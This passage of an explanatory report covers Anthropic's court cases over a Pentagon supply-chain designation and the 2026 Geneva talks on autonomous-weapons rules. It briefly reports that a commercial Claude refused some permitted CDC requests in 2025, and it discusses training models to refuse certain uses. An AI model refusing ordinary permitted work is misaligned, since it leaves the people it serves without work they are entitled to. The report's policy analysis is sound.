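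Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the government under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that such manipulation does not require a bad motive. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

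| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Manipulate a product so that it fails to function, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

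The different definitions explain much of the disagreement, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts differed about why the government acted. The timing supports the majority, because Hegseth tied the designation to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk it posed had grown. The government may have had both motives, and the breadth of Hegseth's ban on contractors is easier to explain as punishment than as a way to keep one model out of military systems.

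Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the act lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that the word refers to deceptive acts and so does not cover openly enforcing a restriction. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

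On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

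The designation still in force keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and agencies. In September the Pentagon said it no longer used any Anthropic products and had removed them from the Maven Smart System.

### Elected governments and unwilling suppliers

The government's best argument is about democratic control, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If suppliers could choose among lawful uses, a commander might depend on ten programs with ten sets of conditions, which military lawyers would have to interpret during a battle. If one supplier banned "autonomous warfare," a ship's crew that needed its software to stop 40 incoming drones could not wait to find out whether the ban covered defensive fire. A company with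 worse motives than Anthropic's might refuse to let its software help defend an ally it disliked.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. An AI model adds to this uncertainty because its maker's rules can affect how the model behaves as well as what the contract allows. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody showed that it was deliberate, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

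The supplier's best argument rests on its knowledge of its own product. Anthropic had tested Claude and thought it too unreliable to choose whom to kill, which reviewers under Directive 3000.09 would need to know. Setting a limit on that basis does not put the company in command of the military, just as an engineer who sets a bridge's weight limit does not take command of the army that wants to cross it. A company, like a person, also has a right to decide what it will help to do, and the government remains free to buy elsewhere. Suppliers who can refuse are also one more check on a leader who wants to misuse a weapon.

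"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it seems. No American law requires a human in the loop, and the directive is an internal policy. The Pentagon can rewrite it and can waive the senior review it requires. If a contract allows any lawful use, the Pentagon can therefore loosen one of the main limits on itself without asking Congress.

The engineering argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude's unreliability is a technical problem that better models may solve, but how much a government should be allowed to watch its citizens is a political question that legislators have a better claim than a company to answer. Anthropic's strongest argument on surveillance is therefore that it has a right to refuse to take part, whether or not it is a better judge than Congress.

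The two principles are mostly compatible if either side can walk away, because the government still decides how it fights and the supplier still decides what it sells. They conflict when the government punishes a supplier for refusing, or when it has no other supplier and a refusal is therefore a veto. The Pentagon had alternatives, as Hegseth pointed out, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The democratic argument justified ending the contract and keeping Claude out of military systems, but not telling every military contractor to stop doing business with Anthropic.

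### What other companies accepted

Under Hegseth's January order, any company that signs a new AI contract with the Pentagon should be accepting "any lawful use". On 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal that lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, though as the head of a rival company he was hardly a neutral judge. The Pentagon's general AI platform also offers models from Google and from Elon Musk's company xAI. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

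A technical safeguard could still restrain the Pentagon under such a contract if it made the model refuse certain tasks and the Pentagon could not remove it. A promise to follow existing law and policy would add little restraint on autonomous weapons, since the directive allows them without a human in the loop. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier also has to consider that refusing a use, or training a model to refuse it, could lead to its own designation.

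Anthropic's refusal led to the removal of its model from military systems within about six months, but it did not change how closely people must supervise American weapons. Pentagon officials still set that level for each weapon, under a phrase they have not defined. A supplier has more influence when its product is hard to replace or when several suppliers refuse together, and neither was true in early 2026. Congress could set a minimum level of supervision by law. The "any lawful use" clause would then no longer cover uses below that minimum, whichever company signed the contract.

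## The Geneva talks on a treaty, to November 2026

If Congress set a minimum level of supervision, it would bind only American forces, and their commanders would still worry about rivals with no such rule. A treaty could bind both sides in a war. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, and by November 2026 a clear majority of participating governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Russia and the United States did not, and under the forum's procedure either could block the negotiations.

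### A forum where every state has a veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions are in five protocols on matters such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a treaty often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers because it banned a weapon before any army had used it in war. That protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

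CCW parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. The big military powers take part partly because a majority cannot impose rules on them. The consensus rule also lets each of them block the start of negotiations, any word in the text, and the final result.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up the GGE on LAWS. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not binding and do not ban any weapon.

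In 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a complete draft protocol in 2023 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Later that year the parties took a more cautious course, asking the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and leaving open whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025).

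The group, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked on these elements in 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, but reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling.

### What the draft rules say

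The draft takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The December 2025 version by the GGE on LAWS contains three main kinds of rule:

- **Prohibitions.** States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use. They also may not use one if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.
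- **Limits on use.** States should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- **Human control.** States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with a responsible chain of command and some means of switching the weapon off or having it disable itself.

Under these rules, a commander who sent a swarm to hunt rocket launchers might limit it to launchers, to an area ten kilometres across, to 30 minutes and to 12 attacks. Nobody would have to approve each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says that In den Bosch had asked delegates whether people must always exercise control during an attack or can do so beforehand. The word "context-appropriate" allowed for both. The draft also says that states "should" adopt these limits and controls, which is weaker than the wording of the prohibitions.

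The text became weaker during 2026. An earlier version had allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. By July that rule was gone, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An autonomous weapon sent to attack the bus might find it only after the soldiers had got off and the bus had returned to civilian use.

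The text lost more provisions in the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held days later, records several states listing them. Brazil regretted that the final report no longer required weapons to be reliable and predictable or their use to be traceable, and that it omitted the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Ireland said the report had also dropped a requirement to review weapons again after modification. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for making fundamental changes at the last minute.

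The final report still contains limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, according to 日本時事新聞. It also calls for measures against automation bias.

Its definition leaves out many of the systems that cause concern. A weapon falls outside it if the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the particular targets and the timing. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch explained that selecting a particular formation as a group counts as choosing particular targets, but selecting a whole class of targets does not. The Pentagon's directive draws a similar distinction. A swarm attacking a convoy that its operator had picked out would therefore fall outside the rules, as would targeting support systems such as Lavender.

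The rules are also written for armed conflict, so they would do little to stop a ruler from using autonomous weapons against a parliament. The ICRC proposed adding a ban "in all circumstances" on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people, which might prevent such use. It pointed out that police could otherwise adopt these weapons and criminals could acquire them. The group did not include the ban.

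### Would a limit on drones per operator help?

The December draft sets no limit on how many units one operator may supervise, and accounts of the final report mention none. A treaty limit of, for example, five armed drones per person would prevent a ruler from running a large force with a few hand-picked operators. This would make it harder for a small group to seize power, a danger the Geneva rules barely address. The limit would also weaken countries with many drones and few recruits, which might include Ukraine and Taiwan.

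The limit would do less to protect the people the drones might kill, because the number of drones does not determine how long an operator has for each decision. An operator with five drones that each propose a target every minute has 12 seconds per proposal, while one with 50 drones that each propose a target every hour has 72 seconds. A minimum time for each approval would protect people more directly, provided operators also had independent evidence to check.

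A limit on its own could reduce supervision. If it applied only to supervised drones, an army could avoid it by launching unsupervised ones. The treaty would therefore also have to require a person to approve each attack, or at least be able to stop it. It would probably also need an exception for interceptors that defend against hundreds of incoming drones.

The draft's closest equivalent is its limit on the number of engagements, though it does not specify the maximum. If each activation allowed at most ten engagements, a commander who wanted 100 would have to activate weapons ten times. That would limit the damage from one bad decision, but the commander could make all ten decisions within a minute.

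### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 under Swiss ambassador Julian Thöni. Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they continued to discuss what the expert group should do next.

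The United States had proposed a non-binding document, arguing that states could start using it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. Most states backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028. The table compares these proposals with the decision, based on figures in 日本時事新聞.

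| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Majority | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority's text changed in the last two days. His newsletter openly favours a treaty, but the sequence he gives is detailed:

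1. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
3. That night, the supporters of a treaty offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" and then without it.
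4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised the delegation to accept any negotiations. The parties adopted the weakened text that morning. They also endorsed the September elements and told the group to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

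Jurist reports that the Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The word "elaborate" probably matters less than the other changes. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because without them states have not agreed on what they are drafting.

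The talks have made some progress, since the group's task has moved from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023, and then to the instrument itself. But the group must also agree on its 2028 recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can again block a binding protocol.

### Do the strongest states resist rules?

A vote three weeks earlier in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee shows states' opinions more clearly, because no state has a veto there. On 29 October, 163 states supported a resolution calling on CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China. The previous year's resolution had attracted 156 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. That earlier resolution had asked only for work on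 the elements "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly).

Voting for a resolution commits a state to very little, so fewer states firmly support a treaty than vote for resolutions. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, but Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty.

The next table sets states' military standing beside their positions, mostly as they stated them in the United Nations transcript.

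| State | Military standing | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Largest military budget, and plans for a vast drone force | Non-binding rules only |
| Russia | Uses drones that choose their own targets | No new limits, and each state decides how people exercise control |
| Israel | Has long made autonomous weapons such as the Harpy | More talks, without deciding the legal form |
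| China | Leading drone manufacturer, now testing swarms | Development of rules by consensus |
| India | One of the largest armies | More discussion, and no stigma for the technology |
| Ukraine | Fights with drones on a huge scale | Did not speak in the September debate |
| Turkey | Major exporter of armed drones | No binding treaty |
| France | Nuclear power and major arms exporter | Willing to negotiate, but flexible |
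| Germany | Large arms industry | A "meaningful instrument" |
| United Kingdom | Nuclear power | A mandate with broad support |
| The seven states seeking a fast treaty | Small or middle-sized military powers | A binding protocol within a year |

The table partly supports the claim that states that lead in the technology resist rules and other states want them. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the resolution, and the seven states that wanted a treaty soonest have less to give up.

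China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper, it supported banning autonomous weapons that combine several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop after launch and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and keep its swarms. France, which is willing to negotiate, is another exception, as is nuclear-armed Pakistan, which has called for a ban since 2013. Løvold quotes Pakistan as telling the conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

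Some weaker states are exceptions too. North Korea and Belarus are not known to lead in this technology, but both are allies of Russia. Turkey is a middle-sized power, but it has a successful drone industry to protect. States that face a stronger neighbour have reasons to take either side. The Philippines, which has a maritime dispute with China, supports negotiations that might restrain a richer rival. Ukraine depends on drones to make up for a shortage of soldiers, which may explain its silence. A state's position therefore seems to depend less on its overall strength than on whether it, or a close ally, expects to use or sell these weapons soon.

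Supporters of a treaty have some public backing. In an Ipsos poll for Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. But that opposition may be fragile. Horowitz found in a 2016 survey experiment that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when they read that other countries were developing them, or that the weapons would protect American troops.

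### The case against a treaty

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing reason for more restrictions. The United States similarly argued in its paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians. General rules do have the advantage of applying to weapons nobody has invented yet.

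The law's general rules require every feasible precaution but do not specify how long a drone may search for a target after launch, so a commander can still be unsure what to do. A treaty that set limits on duration and targets would give commanders clearer instructions and courts a clearer test. In den Bosch told Reuters that some states also want new rules to close possible gaps in accountability, as ThePrint reports. The American argument about civilians supports allowing carefully designed weapons, which the draft already permits with restrictions.

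The US argument that technology changes quickly is stronger, since a limit written for today's drones might make little sense in ten years. Norway and Switzerland suggested combining binding rules with non-binding guidance. States could put lasting principles in the protocol and revise the technical standards more often, but each revision under the CCW would need consensus.

#### Can anyone check compliance?

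Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but whether a drone waits for human approval may depend on one setting in its software. If a country secretly installed forbidden software on 1% of its 10,000 drones, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered drones. But the country could install the software the day after the inspectors left, so even a perfect inspection would give little evidence of how the country would fight.

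States are also unlikely to let inspectors see much. When Turkey accepted the September report, it said that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft includes no provision for international inspections. Each state would investigate incidents involving its own weapons, which is a weak check if the state ordered the attack.

Some breaches would be easier to detect. A drone without an antenna cannot receive approval in flight, and a captured computer may reveal what its makers trained it to attack, as one did in Zaporizhzhia. Inspectors could also watch trials or check that weapons keep tamper-evident records. Evidence from a single strike would usually be incomplete, as it was in Libya. A ban on software that targets people might therefore be easier to check than a requirement for "appropriate" human control. An image-recognition program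 trained to find soldiers is physical evidence of a breach, while investigators could argue for years about what was appropriate.

A treaty can influence states even without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and such lasers have not become ordinary weapons. That precedent is encouraging but limited, because armies can fight well without blinding people. Autonomous attack is much more valuable to them when jamming cuts radio links.

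#### What if rivals cheat or refuse to join?

A state that complied with a treaty might lose a battle to one that did not. States that comply in peacetime may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the danger from Russia, which had never joined. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

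One answer is to let states suspend the rules against an enemy that breaks them. Many governments attached such a condition to the 1925 ban on using poison gas. A similar condition would make joining a treaty on autonomous weapons safer, but because breaches are so hard to prove, a false accusation could end restraint on both sides.

A treaty without the great powers could still affect the arms trade. Members could refuse to make, buy or export banned weapons, and companies that sell to many countries might design their products to comply. The mine ban reduced production and trade even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably have more effect on the drones that smaller states buy than on American and Chinese swarms built for a war over Taiwan.

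### Routes outside the consensus rule

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In den Bosch said in March that states would miss this deadline. Løvold argues that governments serious about a treaty now have to pursue it outside the Geneva talks, and they have several ways of doing so.

They could first use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of its parties require a conference on a new protocol. Panama suggested exploring this option in September. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties, just over half, as ready to move to negotiations. But those parties may not all support this procedure, and the conference might still need consensus to adopt a protocol.

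The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. It has already held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where In den Bosch gave a briefing on the Geneva work, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* from the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later.

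Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then write stronger rules, including the ban on targeting people that the Geneva group left out. The United States and Russia would almost certainly stay away, and other states might too. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the CCW, and India opposed creating parallel rules.

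States could start treaty talks elsewhere without leaving those in Geneva, where the expert group meets again on 1 March 2027. A separate draft supported by many governments could put pressure on the group before its 2028 report, but it could also give Russia and the United States a reason to say that the CCW no longer needed to produce its own draft.
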